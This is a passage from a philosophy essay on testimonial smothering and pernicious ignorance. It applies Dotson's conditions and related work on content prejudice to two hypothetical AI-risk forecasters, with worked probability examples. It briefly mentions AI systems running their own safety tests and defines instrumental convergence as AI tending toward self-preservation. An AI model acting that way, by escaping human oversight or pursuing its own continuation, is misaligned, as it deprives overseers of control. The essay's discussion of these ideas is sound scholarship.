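Goetze therefore treats smothering as a kind of anticipatory epistemic injustice. In both, the speaker expects something bad to follow from her testimony. In smothering, the first bad thing she expects is that her hearers won't understand, and any further harm comes from that. Goetze gives the example of two students who hold back in a class discussion of abortion. A woman expects classmates to use her experience to attack her character, which is anticipatory epistemic injustice but not smothering. A trans man smothers his testimony because he expects that his classmates won't know enough to make sense of his having had an abortion.

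Goetze's proposal handles these cases better than either of the others, although it also ties smothering to Lee's requirement that the speaker be marginalised. Bayruns García would say that the classification doesn't matter much. He argues that distinctness shouldn't be the main test of whether a concept belongs in the literature, and that Lee's belongs there because it helps theorists find remedies. But the cases need different remedies, which is a good reason to keep them apart. Teaching police officers to understand survivors wouldn't help a woman who already expects them to understand her, and reforming the courts wouldn't help the trans student's classmates follow what he says. The debate continued in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, where Lee answered both critics and Bayruns García wrote a second reply, on smothering's "non-epistemic motives".

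### Definitions that leave incompetence out

Shorter definitions of smothering tend to drop the hearer's incompetence. Joly Chock and Matheson describe a speaker who limits her testimony because of the "reasonable risk" that her audience will misunderstand or misapply it. This description doesn't require the audience to demonstrate incompetence, but it keeps the possibility that they will mishandle the testimony.

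Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, describe smothering as a speaker truncating or withholding testimony "in anticipation of hostile uptake". To measure epistemic injustice on online platforms, they represent smothering as the content a speaker could share safely under ideal conditions minus what she shares when she fears hostile conditions. They acknowledge that treating injustice as a measurable deficit is a deliberate simplification.

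This version counts too many silences as smothering. It includes people who stay silent because they expect their hearers to understand them and then punish them. McWilliams would look for testimonial withdrawal in those cases instead. It would also include Goetze's survivor, if a hostile courtroom is enough.

It also leaves out some silences that should count, such as Dotson's own in front of a listener she remembers from her youth, who was willing to listen and not at all hostile. A platform could use the shortfall to find where people are holding back, but someone would still have to ask them why.

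### What a forecast asks of its hearer

The hearer of a forecast needs to understand probabilities, conditional claims and statements of uncertainty, which ordinary conversation doesn't test very often. Conditional claims are especially easy to lose. Suppose Ana thinks the probability of catastrophe is 20% if companies let AI systems run their own safety tests and 5% if they don't, and that there is a one-in-three chance that they will. Her overall figure is then

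(1/3 × 20%) + (2/3 × 5%) = 10%.

A colleague who remembers only the "20%" will think her forecast was twice as high as it was. He will also draw the wrong lesson if companies keep humans in charge of the tests and nothing goes wrong, because the 20% did not apply to that situation.

Ben's forecast can go wrong in the same way. He might put the probability at 0.05% if companies continue their current testing, which he is almost sure they will. A colleague might then quote the 0.05% in a proposal to end the testing, even though the figure assumes that the testing continues.

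Forecasters also say how firmly they hold their numbers. Ana might add that good evidence could move her to anywhere between 2% and 30%. One hearer may remember only the 30%, and another may conclude that she has no idea. Ben might say that he has little confidence in the reasoning behind his estimate, and his colleagues may take this as an admission that the true figure is high. A competent hearer needs to notice that the speaker said "if" or gave a range, and to ask why if he isn't sure, but he doesn't need to calculate anything.

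There is good evidence that people misread probabilities expressed in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" to mean at most 10%. Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, found that laypeople in 25 samples from 24 countries tended to read such terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their readings came closer to the intended ones when the numerical range appeared next to the words.

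If this carries over to AI, people will hear "very unlikely" as less unlikely than the speaker means, and "very likely" as less likely. Both errors are towards the middle, so they don't consistently favour either alarm or reassurance. Even a reader who knows the panel's scale couldn't tell Ana's 10% from Ben's 0.1%, since both fall within "very unlikely".

An ordinary hearer who takes "very unlikely" to mean 30% has misunderstood and has no reason to suspect it, so for that sentence he lacks both of Dotson's skills. But the misunderstanding is partly due to the wording, which the speaker can improve by adding a number. The samples were also laypeople reading about the climate, and Ana's fellow engineers may do better. A forecaster who has only ever said "very unlikely" hasn't yet learned much about whether her colleagues can understand her.

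### Unfamiliar terms

Specialists can lack knowledge of a different kind. In *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with ideas from AI safety. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. Yet 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned participants were the least familiar with AI safety concepts.

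Not knowing the term "instrumental convergence" is weak evidence that Ana's unconcerned colleagues can't understand her. Many people who have never heard the term could follow the idea after one sentence of explanation, and some will have thought of it themselves under another name. An engineer who says "I don't know that term, what does it mean?" is showing the second of Dotson's skills. Ana can also give her estimate of 10% without mentioning instrumental convergence.

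Learning that a colleague doesn't know the term would tell Ana little about his competence. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of her colleagues are incompetent to receive her forecast, and that 90% of the incompetent ones and 75% of the competent ones don't know the term. Then 78% of all her colleagues don't know it, close to the 79% in Field's survey, and about 23% of those are incompetent (0.18 ÷ 0.78). Ana's estimate that a colleague is incompetent would rise only from 20% to 23%, which gives her no reason to withhold her forecast from him.

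The link between familiarity and concern doesn't prove much either. Learning the concepts may worry people, but people who are already worried may also read more about the subject, and some experts may have found the basic argument weak and not bothered to learn the vocabulary. Knowing the vocabulary also doesn't make someone a good listener. Ben's colleagues at the safety organisation probably all know what instrumental convergence is, but they may still take his low number as proof that he doesn't.

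How a colleague responds to correction is much better evidence. Suppose Ana's colleague hears "10%" as a prediction of doom, and she explains that she expects things to turn out fine. If he says "Oh, I see, so it's more like a fire risk", he now understands her. If he says "So now you're backing down", he has misunderstood her a second time by taking her correction as a retreat. Ben may be misunderstood in a similar way if he says that a small risk still deserves precautions and his colleague replies that he is finally admitting the danger. After a few such exchanges, either of them could say that their hearers had demonstrated incompetence, even on the strict reading.

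## Pernicious ignorance

Dotson's third condition requires that the hearer's incompetence follow, or appear to follow, from pernicious ignorance. This excludes cases where a hearer misunderstands without noticing because he is tired or a lorry went past. Dotson's idea of pernicious ignorance builds on a simpler one, reliable ignorance, which need not harm anyone.

### From reliable to pernicious

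Reliable ignorance is consistent, or "follows from a predictable epistemic gap in cognitive resources". Dotson's example is a three-year-old who doesn't know how people vote in Michigan. Anyone could predict this ignorance, and it ordinarily does no harm. *Epistemic Violence*, a New Discourses encyclopedia entry hostile to her work, quotes the passage at length.

Situated ignorance is a gap in knowledge that comes from a person's social position. Vince imagines a man who asks a woman whether periods are "really that bad". He can't easily know, because he has never had one. Ordinary gaps in knowledge are easier to close. Carli, a footballer, knows more about football than Dana does, but Dana could learn about it fairly easily if she wanted to. If Dana is upper class, she would find it much harder to learn what working-class motherhood is like, though she could still learn a good deal by listening.

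The man's ignorance becomes pernicious when it harms someone in a particular context. If he is the woman's boss, he may refuse her sick leave because he doesn't understand how much pain she is in. If he is a stranger on a bus, the same ignorance may never affect her. Dotson therefore says that identifying pernicious ignorance means looking at who has power over whom, as well as what the hearer doesn't know.

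Mohamed describes ignorance, in Dotson's sense, as being incompetent in some domain without knowing it. That makes ignorance hard to distinguish from the testimonial incompetence it is supposed to explain. It is clearer to treat the ignorance as the cause of the incompetence. For example, a boss doesn't know how painful periods can be, so when an employee tells him she can't stand up, he takes it as an excuse.

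Dotson cares about reliability because she wants to explain *practices* of silencing. An accidental misunderstanding may never happen again, but a boss with a predictable gap in his knowledge will probably misunderstand the next employee too.

### Whether the hearer is at fault

Dotson writes that "intentions and culpability do not determine epistemic violence in testimony", and she makes no exception for children. Whether ignorance is pernicious depends on its effect on the speaker. The employee goes without sick leave whether her boss avoided the subject on purpose or never came across it. Vince thinks situated ignorance is probably unconscious and blameless, but adds that people may have a duty to find out what they are likely to be missing.

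Gideon Rosen holds that people are culpable for their ignorance only if it results from an earlier act they knew was wrong. Freedman (2024), in *Knowing Better*, defends a more demanding view about what she calls motivated ignorance, in which members of a dominant social group benefit from not knowing something. Such ignorance needn't be wilful, because a person can benefit from not knowing a fact she has never thought about. Freedman still holds the person culpable if her advantages come at other people's expense and the fact is "ordinarily and easily knowable". For example, anyone with an internet connection and 15 minutes can find out that Black people make up nearly 13% of the US population but hold less than 3% of its wealth.

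Freedman also allows excuses for ignorance. A 17-year-old who grew up in a Ku Klux Klan community is arguably less culpable for her false beliefs about race, and institutions sometimes hide facts so well that the public can't yet learn them easily.

Freedman presents motivated ignorance as a clear instance of Dotson's pernicious ignorance, but Dotson's category is broader. The boss may gain nothing by misunderstanding his employee, and his ignorance can still be pernicious. A speaker can therefore conclude that her hearer's ignorance is pernicious without choosing between Rosen and Freedman or deciding whether he is a bad person.

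### What "appear to follow from" adds

Speakers can't inspect their hearers' minds, so Dotson lets them judge by how hearers appear. Her wording even covers some hearers who aren't ignorant. A paper whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *Dismissive Incomprehension* analyses people who pretend not to understand a speaker in order to undermine her. A manager who says "I honestly have no idea what you mean by harassment" may know what the speaker means. If she believes him, she has the same reason to stop talking as she would if he really didn't know.

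Smothering can therefore occur without epistemic violence, which requires real pernicious ignorance, not just its appearance. Suppose a speaker reasonably mistakes a shy expert's silence for a failure to understand and changes the subject. The speaker's own silence can meet the third condition even though the expert has done nothing to her. The manager did wrong the speaker in the earlier case, but by deceiving her, not through ignorance. Meeting the condition explains why a speaker stopped, but showing that her hearer wronged her takes a further argument.

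The appearance also has to be reasonable, as Vince assumes it is. Calder, in *‘Testimonial Throttling’ and Epistemic Injustice*, describes an employee at a job centre who gives a white man detailed advice about industries and interviews, but gives an equally qualified Black woman some pamphlets because he believes Black women are lazy and stupid. Calder calls this testimonial throttling, in which a speaker cuts his testimony because he is biased against his audience. The woman may well *appear* to this man incapable of using the advice. If any appearance were enough, he could describe his own prejudice as her pernicious ignorance.

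### Rape myths as evidence

Vince's argument about rape myths is an example of good evidence for this condition. Rape myths are false beliefs that tend to make victims look blameworthy and rapists look better than they are, often by denying that they are rapists. Vince counts these beliefs as ignorance because they are false, as reliable because they are common, and as pernicious because they cause harm.

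Surveys show that rape myths are common. In a 2010 study of 2,338 students, 53% believed that a woman's actions had caused her assault. A 2011 review found that between 25% and 35% of people agreed with most rape myths and 66% agreed with some. It also found that 43% of attorneys accepted them to a moderate or high degree, and attorneys' understanding matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to bring a case.

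In a 2009 study of women who hadn't reported a rape to the police, 73% said they feared that people would think they were responsible, and 49% feared that some people wouldn't believe them. These fears closely match the myths that victims bring rape on themselves and that women lie about it. Vince argues that the best explanation is that the myths influence the women's decisions not to report.

This is plausible, but the figures don't prove it. The surveys of beliefs and the study of reasons covered different people, and a woman who fears blame may fear it from her family rather than the police. The 2009 study also left out women who had been drinking, who didn't speak good English or who didn't want a vaginal examination. Vince suspects the true figure for fear of blame is higher.

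The evidence of harm is also mixed. Men who accept rape myths are more likely to commit sexual violence, but other attitudes might explain part of this correlation. The harm to a victim who can't report her rape is more direct, and it is enough to meet Dotson's condition. Vince also argues that pornography spreads the myths, but the condition doesn't depend on where the ignorance comes from.

Vince has a second, weaker argument for the same conclusion. Men lack direct access to what it is like to be a woman who fears male violence, so a policeman has situated ignorance just because he is a man. Vince says that this ignorance allows most cases to meet the third condition, as long as there is also a harm. But if every policeman has this ignorance, it can't explain why a victim might reasonably talk to one and not another. Learning that an officer thinks short skirts invite rape tells her much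 more than knowing he is a man.

### When nobody knows the answer

Researchers can show that rape myths are false. But suppose Ana's colleague Colin dismisses all talk of an AI catastrophe as science fiction, though he has never read an argument for taking it seriously. At Ben's organisation, Mara says that anyone who puts the risk below 1% is fooling himself, though she has never read an argument for a low number. People who are worried about AI will be tempted to call Colin ignorant, and people who aren't will be tempted to call Mara ignorant.

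But a person can only be ignorant of something that is true. Dotson describes reliable ignorance as a failure to detect the truth in some domain. Freedman adopts the philosopher Rik Peels's view that someone is ignorant of a true proposition if she disbelieves it, suspends judgement about it or has never considered it. If no catastrophe is coming, Colin isn't ignorant of one, even if he was lazy in forming his view. Ana can't say that he is probably mistaken about what will happen, because she thinks there is a 90% chance that things will turn out as he expects.

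Mara's belief is about the size of the risk, so calling her ignorant of how small it is assumes that Ben's estimate is roughly right. If citing a forecast were enough to establish a hearer's ignorance, Ana could cite her 10% to show that anyone who agreed with Ben was ignorant, and Ben could do the same with his estimate to anyone who agreed with Ana.

Even waiting may not settle whose estimate was better. If no catastrophe happens, that outcome was 99.9% likely on an estimate of 0.1% and 90% likely on Ana's estimate of 10%, so it favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.999 ÷ 0.9). A catastrophe would favour Ana's estimate by a factor of 100.

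All four of them are ignorant in a looser sense. Roy and Zeckhauser's *The anatomy of ignorance* distinguishes risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Rolling two dice involves risk, because the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. Predicting the stock market a year ahead involves uncertainty, because the probabilities are unknown. People face ignorance when they haven't identified some of the things that could happen. Forecasts about advanced AI probably involve some of this ignorance. But if Ana and Colin share it, it can't be why he misunderstands her.

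Colin and Mara may still be ignorant of things people can know now, including the arguments, what Ana and Ben mean, and the limits of their own judgement.

### Ignorance of the arguments

People can know what others have argued about AI without knowing what AI will do. If Colin says that no expert worries about catastrophe, he is wrong whatever happens later, because most of the experts in Field's survey thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. About a fifth of them didn't agree, so Mara would also be wrong to say that every expert thinks so.

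This kind of ignorance can easily be reliable. Colin may work in an office where the subject comes up only in jokes, and Mara may have learned about AI from a reading list of only worried authors. Anyone who knew this could predict what each of them hasn't read. But in Vince's terms, the gap looks more like Dana's ignorance of football than her ignorance of working-class motherhood, because Colin and Mara could each fill much of it in an afternoon.

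That also makes the ignorance harder to excuse. Freedman sets aside facts that nobody could easily discover, such as how many times Churchill sneezed in 1926. For now, whether AI will cause a catastrophe is also that hard to discover, but the main arguments on each side are much easier to find. Colin might benefit from not looking for them if he owns shares in the company, and Mara might if her salary depends on donors who think the risk is high. These cases stretch Freedman's account because neither person has to belong to a dominant social group to benefit, but the incentives are similar.

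Simion (2023) argues that resisting available evidence is a kind of epistemic malfunction, and counts things that indicate knowledge as evidence. One of her cases involves a highly reliable expert on the geography of Glasgow. Anyone who resists what this expert says about the city is resisting someone who knows. Ana doesn't know whether there will be a catastrophe, so her 10% estimate isn't evidence in the same way. But if she tells Colin that a system failed a safety test last week, she is reporting something she knows, and he would be resisting evidence if he dismissed it. Mara would also be resisting evidence if Ben told her that a system had passed a safety test and she refused to look at the result.

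Not having read something is still a poor reason to call a person perniciously ignorant. Nobody can read every argument, and a physicist may reject a design for a perpetual motion machine unread because she knows why such machines fail in general. Colin might also have a general reason, such as the long record of failed predictions that the world was about to end. Mara might say that organisations habitually underestimate the dangers of what they build. These reasons may not be good enough, but each has some basis, and a hearer who gives one is at least disagreeing with the speaker.

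The gap in their reading also has to cause a misunderstanding. It does if Colin thinks that no expert worries about AI and so takes Ana's 10% as a symptom of anxiety rather than a judgement about evidence, or if Mara thinks that no informed person is relaxed and so takes Ben's low number as public relations. Whether either of them is also prejudiced against what the speaker says is a separate matter. If Colin understands that Ana means her 10% seriously and still thinks it absurd, his ignorance of the arguments may be regrettable, but it hasn't made him incompetent to receive her testimony.

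### Ignorance of what the speaker means

There is already a fact about what Ana means by "10%". If Colin thinks she is predicting the end of the world, he is wrong now, whether or not the world later ends. Mara makes a similar mistake if she thinks Ben's estimate means that nobody should work on safety. This reply avoids the difficulty about forecasts completely, because Ana and Ben can know what they are claiming without being right about AI.

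A hearer's mistake about what a speaker means makes him incompetent, but it satisfies the third condition only if it also has a predictable cause. Colin might believe that everyone who talks about AI catastrophe means the killer robots he has seen in films. Mara might believe that everyone who gives a low number thinks technology never does harm. Beliefs like these would make each of them misread one speaker after another.

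Like rape myths, they are also false beliefs about a group of speakers, and researchers could measure them. They could ask people like Ana and Ben what they think, ask their colleagues what such people think, and compare the answers. If most of Colin's profession believed that anyone who says "10%" expects doom, Ana would have much better evidence than one irritating conversation. To complete the case as Vince does, the researchers would also have to find that people with forecasts kept quiet because they expected this misreading. The comparison with rape myths ends there and does not suggest that the harms are comparable.

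A single misheard number wouldn't count as pernicious ignorance. If Colin hears "10%" as "certain" because he was reading an email, Ana can repeat it. Pretended confusion is a harder case. Colin may say "I don't know what 'catastrophe' even means" when he knows perfectly well, and Mara may ask Ben what "safe" means when she also knows. Neither would be ignorant, but a speaker who reasonably believed the pretence could still meet Dotson's condition as worded.

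### Ignorance of one's own limits

Colin may also overestimate his ability to judge the question. Suppose he has spent ten years writing payroll software and thinks this qualifies him to rule out a catastrophe. If it doesn't, he is ignorant of a fact about himself, whether or not a catastrophe happens. Mara might assume that after five years at a safety organisation she would have heard any good argument for a low estimate. If her colleagues never pass such arguments on, she is mistaken.

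This reply is easy to abuse. Nobody has a track record of forecasting catastrophes from advanced AI, so Ana and Ben both have limits, and an impatient speaker can accuse any critic of not knowing their own limits. The accusation does have a real basis. *Tracking Privilege-Preserving Epistemic Pushback in Feminist and Critical Race Philosophy Classes* argues that when members of dominant groups resist discussing the injustices that others suffer, their resistance is often wilful ignorance rather than scepticism or critical thinking. A teacher in those classes can point to injustices that people have lived through. The catastrophe Ana predicts and the safe future Ben predicts haven't happened, so neither of them can diagnose wilful ignorance from doubt alone.

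A hearer's inconsistency is better evidence. Colin might tell Ana that nobody can predict the future, then assure her that AI will be fine. Mara might tell Ben that nobody could be confident enough to say 0.1%, then say she is certain the risk is higher than 50%. Colin and Mara have each noticed a limit on human forecasting but failed to apply it to their own forecasts. If they do this regularly, Ana and Ben have evidence of a predictable gap. If Colin says only that nobody can predict the future, he has recognised his limits, and Ana should probably take him at his word.

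Furman (2016), in *Culpable Ignorance and Suppressed Disagreement in the Context of Evidence-Based Policy*, uses AIDS denialism in South Africa to raise a related problem. It is fairly uncontroversial that policy makers should defer to experts on scientific facts, but much less clear what they should do when scientists are divided. A policy maker who doubts that HIV causes AIDS is mistaken about a fact, whereas one who doubts a forecast about AI may be choosing between experts who disagree. A speaker would need to show that she misunderstood the disagreement to call her ignorant.

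### Harm without a proven forecast

Ignorance is pernicious only if it also harms someone. Ana might say that her silence deprives the company of a warning, but this is a harm only if the warning was worth having. Ben might say that his silence lets the organisation waste money on unnecessary precautions, but this assumes that the precautions are unnecessary. Each would be using their own forecast as a premise to show harm.

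Dotson's definition doesn't require that kind of harm. It mentions harm to "another person (or set of persons)", which includes the speaker. Ana may lose a promotion over a misunderstanding, and Mara may stop inviting Ben to meetings because of one. These harms can be shown today, and they don't depend on whose forecast is better.

It is less clear that the silence itself is enough. Vince treats self-silencing as a harm in its own right, at least when reliable ignorance causes it, and attributes the same view to Dotson. Mohamed takes a similar view of Harvin's silence in the library. If every such silence counts, the word "pernicious" adds almost nothing in cases of smothering, because any reliable ignorance that leads a speaker to hold back is harmful by definition. Ana's decision not to mention AI to a neighbour who thinks computers are magic would then make his ignorance pernicious, even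 if she soon forgot about it.

It is more sensible to ask what she loses by staying silent. An engineer who can't discuss risk with her colleagues loses part of her working life and the chance for them to correct her. Ben loses the same chance if he can never explain his estimate at work. That loss may be greater if the estimate is wrong, since the colleagues who can't follow it are also best placed to find the mistake.

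## Whether the speaker must belong to a disadvantaged group

Nothing so far suggests that Ana or Ben belongs to an oppressed group. Both have skilled jobs, and Ana, an engineer at an AI company, is probably well paid. None of Dotson's three conditions mentions the speaker's social position, so taken literally, her definition doesn't require the speaker to belong to such a group. Some philosophers who have taken up her idea would disagree.

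### The case for the requirement

Dotson's three conditions don't require the speaker to belong to a disadvantaged group. Goetze, summarising her account, says that smothering happens to a speaker "from a marginalized social location", as though this were part of the definition. The phrase does fairly describe the people Dotson wrote about. She set out to explain how societies silence members of oppressed groups, and her main examples are Black women and other women of colour.

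Anticipatory epistemic injustice is the broader category in which speakers hold back because they expect trouble. Lee explicitly requires that this expectation come from the speaker's marginalisation. As Goetze explains it, the speaker must have reason to expect trouble because of how audiences usually receive people in her social position. This excludes someone who expects the worst out of anxiety and someone who is merely timid.

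Goetze also excludes a conservative student who softens his views in a class on the ethics of abortion because he fears reprisals. Even if he is right about the reprisals, he suffers no injustice of this kind on Goetze's view, because conservatives are "hardly a marginalized group".

*Content-Focused Epistemic Injustice* (Dembroff and Whitcomb, 2019) uses the philosopher Marilyn Frye's image of a bird cage to explain why the wider pattern might matter so much. Anyone who looks at a single wire will wonder why the bird doesn't fly around it, because only the whole set of wires keeps the bird in. A woman whose doctor, employer and local police all misunderstand her is trapped in the same way. On this view, the conservative student has met only one obstacle.

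Another worry is that if anyone can claim testimonial smothering, privileged speakers may draw attention away from disadvantaged ones. A chief executive who complained that journalists were smothering his testimony would probably get more attention than Harvin did. Davis (2021), in *A Tale of Two Injustices*, describes a milder version in academic philosophy, where philosophers from privileged groups who work on race or gender may face unfair dismissal but may also crowd out the people whose interests are at stake. Davis also expects some people to misuse the idea, and points out that a journal does no injustice by excluding phrenology or white supremacist work.

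These are good reasons to use the word carefully, but weaker reasons to add a fourth condition, because the existing three already exclude most of the abuses. For example, the chief executive's audience probably understands him very well, so his case would not meet all three.

### Prejudice against what is said

The case against the requirement starts from the fact that hearers can be prejudiced against a claim, whoever makes it. Dembroff and Whitcomb take an example from Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. Dorian tells his friend Lord Henry that the actress Sibyl Vane is a genius. Lord Henry replies that "no woman is a genius", because women are "a decorative sex". He is prejudiced against women, not against Dorian, who is a man, but his prejudice makes Dorian's claim seem absurd to him before he has seen Sibyl act.

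Their main real-life example is the Reagan administration's response to HIV in the 1980s. Public health experts warned that the virus was an alarming threat, but officials who thought of it as "the gay disease" rejected the warnings. Most of the experts were heterosexual white men in government and science, so their own identities can hardly explain the rejection.

Lowe (2024), in *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It*, puts such cases into a general scheme. How far a hearer believes testimony depends on how reliable he thinks the speaker is and on how plausible he finds the claim by itself. People may accept a strange story from a very reliable friend, and doubt a dull one from a known liar. Prejudice can distort either judgement:

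| | Speaker-based injustice | Content-based injustice |
|---|---|---|
| What the hearer judges | How reliable the speaker is | How plausible the claim is, whoever makes it |
| What distorts the judgement | Speaker prejudice | Content prejudice |
| Example | A juror thinks Black people lie | Lord Henry thinks no woman can be a genius |

The two kinds of prejudice often occur together. The jurors in *To Kill a Mockingbird* never doubt that Tom Robinson could chop up a wardrobe. But when he says he did chores for a white woman without pay because he felt sorry for her, this clashes with what they believe about Black men and white women. Robinson's white lawyer meets content prejudice alone when he tells the same jury that not all Black people lie. Lowe thinks the idea of testimonial smothering already implies that prejudice is selective in this way, since the speaker leaves out some topics and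 talks freely about others.

Dembroff and Whitcomb say that content-focused injustice can occur when a speaker keeps a claim to herself because she sees that prejudice against its content will stop her hearer from accepting it, and they invite comparison with Dotson's smothering. But smothering requires a hearer who can't understand, and a hearer can understand a claim he refuses to accept. If Lord Henry hears "genius" as lovesick flattery, he has missed Dorian's serious claim about Sibyl's acting, and Dorian would be smothering his testimony if he stopped talking about her acting for that reason. If Lord Henry understands the claim and rejects it out of prejudice, he commits a content-based injustice, but Dorian's later silence isn't smothering.

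### Whom it wrongs

Davis, who developed the idea independently, treats content-based injustice as a kind of testimonial injustice. In one example, a doctor, Preston, starts telling colleagues what he has learned at a conference about fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition. Another doctor, James, cuts him off, saying that those patients only want attention and that there is a reason it affects only women. James insults the patients and also implies that Preston has nothing worth hearing.

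Dembroff and Whitcomb reserve the term "testimonial injustice" for prejudice about the speaker, which, unlike prejudice about content, always insults the speaker personally. Lowe sides with Davis, arguing that Fricker treats prejudice against a speaker's identity as the central case but requires only prejudice in her general definition. Fricker's text seems to support Lowe. In one of her cases, which Davis retells, a journal's referees give scientists too little credit because of a "dogmatic prejudice" against their research method.

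Lowe is probably right that the label isn't worth much argument. Who suffers the wrong matters more. Dembroff and Whitcomb think it is chiefly the group that the claim is about or that hearers associate with the claim. The officials' reaction to the HIV warnings helped keep the public ignorant about gay people, which made it harder for gay people to deal with others as equals. Davis also counts a harm to the speaker, who loses the chance to share what he knows, but this harm may be slight if the speaker is privileged. Preston was irritated for an evening, but the greater harm was to his patients, who lost several doctors who might have understood them.

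This literature is therefore less useful to Ana and Ben than it first appears. Dembroff and Whitcomb limit their central cases to prejudice against oppressed groups, and Davis is concerned with content that people associate with a social identity. Forecasts about AI are usually about everyone, but some concern particular groups. Ana might say that an AI disaster would hit poor countries first, and a colleague might shrug because he thinks little of the people who live there. Ben might say that engineers in those countries are running their systems safely, and a colleague might find this absurd for the same reason.

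Their closest precedent is usually the scientists with the unpopular method. Fricker calls such injustices *incidental* because the prejudice affects its victims in only one setting, whereas systematic injustice also affects them elsewhere, such as at the doctor's or the bank. An incidental injustice can still be serious, and she allows that enough of them could ruin a person's life.

The same distinction, between incidental and systematic cases, best answers the question of who can be smothered. Dotson's definition of pernicious ignorance requires that it harm someone, but not that the person belong to any particular group. A speaker from outside any disadvantaged group can therefore qualify if her silence meets the three conditions, though her case is incidental while Harvin's is systematic. Someone may still prefer to reserve the term "smothering" for systematic cases, but will then need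 another term for what has happened to Ana.

Perrine's *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice* takes a similarly broad view for different reasons. It holds that testimonial injustice happens when something interferes in an important way with a person's capacity to give knowledge, whether or not anyone is prejudiced. Smothering is one form of interference. How important the interference is depends partly on what other chances the person has. For example, a library harms a reader much more by barring her because of her ethnicity or politics than by closing for the night. By this standard, Ana is harmed less if she can discuss her forecast with friends or at conferences than if she meets the same reaction everywhere. Belonging to an oppressed group is then good evidence that a speaker has few other chances to share what she knows, but it isn't a requirement.

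### How common content prejudice is

One objection to the idea of content-based injustice is that everyone has biases about what is plausible. If every such bias wrongs somebody, people wrong one another constantly, and the idea hardly picks out anything important. Lowe replies that speaker prejudice is very common too, since even an accent can affect how far people believe someone. He also thinks that small distortions are small wrongs. A hearer who gives testimony a credence of 0.6 when he owes it 0.65 hasn't significantly wronged the speaker, and even a very careful person might not notice the error. Philosophers can concentrate on large, systematic distortions.

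The reply is reasonable, but a distortion of 0.05 isn't always small when the probabilities are low, and it can change what an organisation does. Suppose a colleague who hears Ana's evidence should raise his probability of catastrophe from 1% to 6%, but bias keeps him at 1%. The shortfall is the same as in Lowe's example, but the right figure is six times his. A precaution that costs 3% of the possible loss, and would completely prevent it, is worth taking at 6% but not at 1%. Ben could make the same complaint about a colleague who should come down from 6% to 1% but doesn't, and so keeps paying for a precaution that isn't worth it. Such a mistake can be expensive without being a grave wrong, and it is still hard to blame anyone for a subtle bias.

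### Scepticism and prejudice

Finding a forecast implausible isn't prejudice in itself. Lowe cites David Hume, who thought that some events, such as a dead man returning to life, are so unlikely that even a good witness shouldn't convince us they happened. Colin can fairly ask for strong evidence before he takes 10% seriously, because AI has never caused a catastrophe of the kind Ana has in mind. Since nobody has lived alongside very advanced AI for a century without an accident, Mara can also fairly ask for strong evidence before she accepts anything below 0.1%.

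Fricker holds that prejudice involves resistance to evidence. Suppose Colin starts at 0.1%, and Ana shows him a test result that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. He should move to about 1%, which would still make him a sceptic, at a tenth of Ana's figure. Suppose Mara starts at 50%, and Ben shows her a result that is ten times as likely if no catastrophe is coming. She should drop to about 9%, which is still more than 90 times Ben's estimate. If Colin stays at 0.1% and Mara at 50% whatever anyone shows them, they begin to look prejudiced.

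In practice, they could disagree about how much weight each result deserves, so a single refusal to change position proves little. As with ignorance, inconsistency is better evidence. For instance, Colin might dismiss a failed safety test as "only a lab result" and then cite a passed one as proof that all is well, or Mara might do the reverse.

### "Doomer" and "industry shill"

"Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to end in disaster. An "industry shill" is someone accused of playing down the danger for money. Both labels describe speakers, but people usually get them because of what they say. Dembroff and Whitcomb mention a similar process, in which sexist men label another man a "feminist" and then stop believing him, so that prejudice against a claim becomes prejudice against the person who made it.

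Fricker divides a speaker's reliability into competence and sincerity. Calling someone a "doomer" mainly questions their competence, because it suggests that a gloomy temperament has spoiled their judgement, whereas calling someone a "shill" questions their sincerity. The second charge is easier to check, because one can ask who pays the speaker. Either label can have some basis. Owning shares in an AI company is a reason to discount a person's reassurances somewhat, and a string of failed predictions is a reason to discount the next one.

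The labels become prejudiced when people apply them despite facts that contradict them. Colin calls Ana a doomer even though she thinks things will probably be fine. Mara calls Ben a shill even though his salary comes from donors who are worried about AI. A critic could even swap the labels, calling Ana a shill because talk of catastrophe makes her employer's products sound powerful, and Ben a doomer just because he works on safety.

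A hearer who uses a label out of ignorance is harder to judge. Perrine discusses a case by the philosopher Ishani Maitra. Zara knows little about supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement in the United States, but she thinks they are ill-informed, so she dismisses a news article because a committed supporter wrote it. Maitra holds that Zara doesn't harm the writer. Perrine is sympathetic to this view, but notes that people may disagree about whether Zara is prejudiced. She may just be badly informed if she is responsible only for the evidence she has, but she looks prejudiced if she is also responsible for evidence she could easily get. The second view seems better for someone like Colin, who could walk over to Ana's desk and ask what she thinks.

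Lowe traces most content prejudice to ideology, which he defines as a system of ideas and attitudes about how society should be structured. An ideology can be true, but the prejudice comes from flawed ones, which contain significant falsehoods or are otherwise inadequate. To last, a flawed ideology needs a way to explain away people who deny its beliefs about the world. One of his examples is the belief that under capitalism everyone gets roughly what they deserve, whose believers dismiss poor people who complain as lazy or envious.

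Either label could belong to an ideology of this kind. Colin might believe that new technology benefits everyone as long as governments leave it alone, and that people who issue warnings are timid or want power. Mara might believe that companies always hide the dangers of their products and need strict public control, and that anyone who denies a danger has taken their money. Both ideologies include false beliefs unrelated to the future of AI. Leaded petrol did not benefit everyone, and Ben has taken no company's money. We can therefore call either ideology flawed without knowing whose forecast is better.

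But one sneer doesn't show that Colin has an ideology. Lowe accepts that some prejudices are purely local, such as a distrust of people called Connor after a few bad experiences with them, and Colin's sneer may come only from a dinner spent next to someone who made tiresome predictions. Lowe adds that people with broadly accurate ideologies can apply them too rigidly, so Colin could be right about AI and still be prejudiced against what Ana says.

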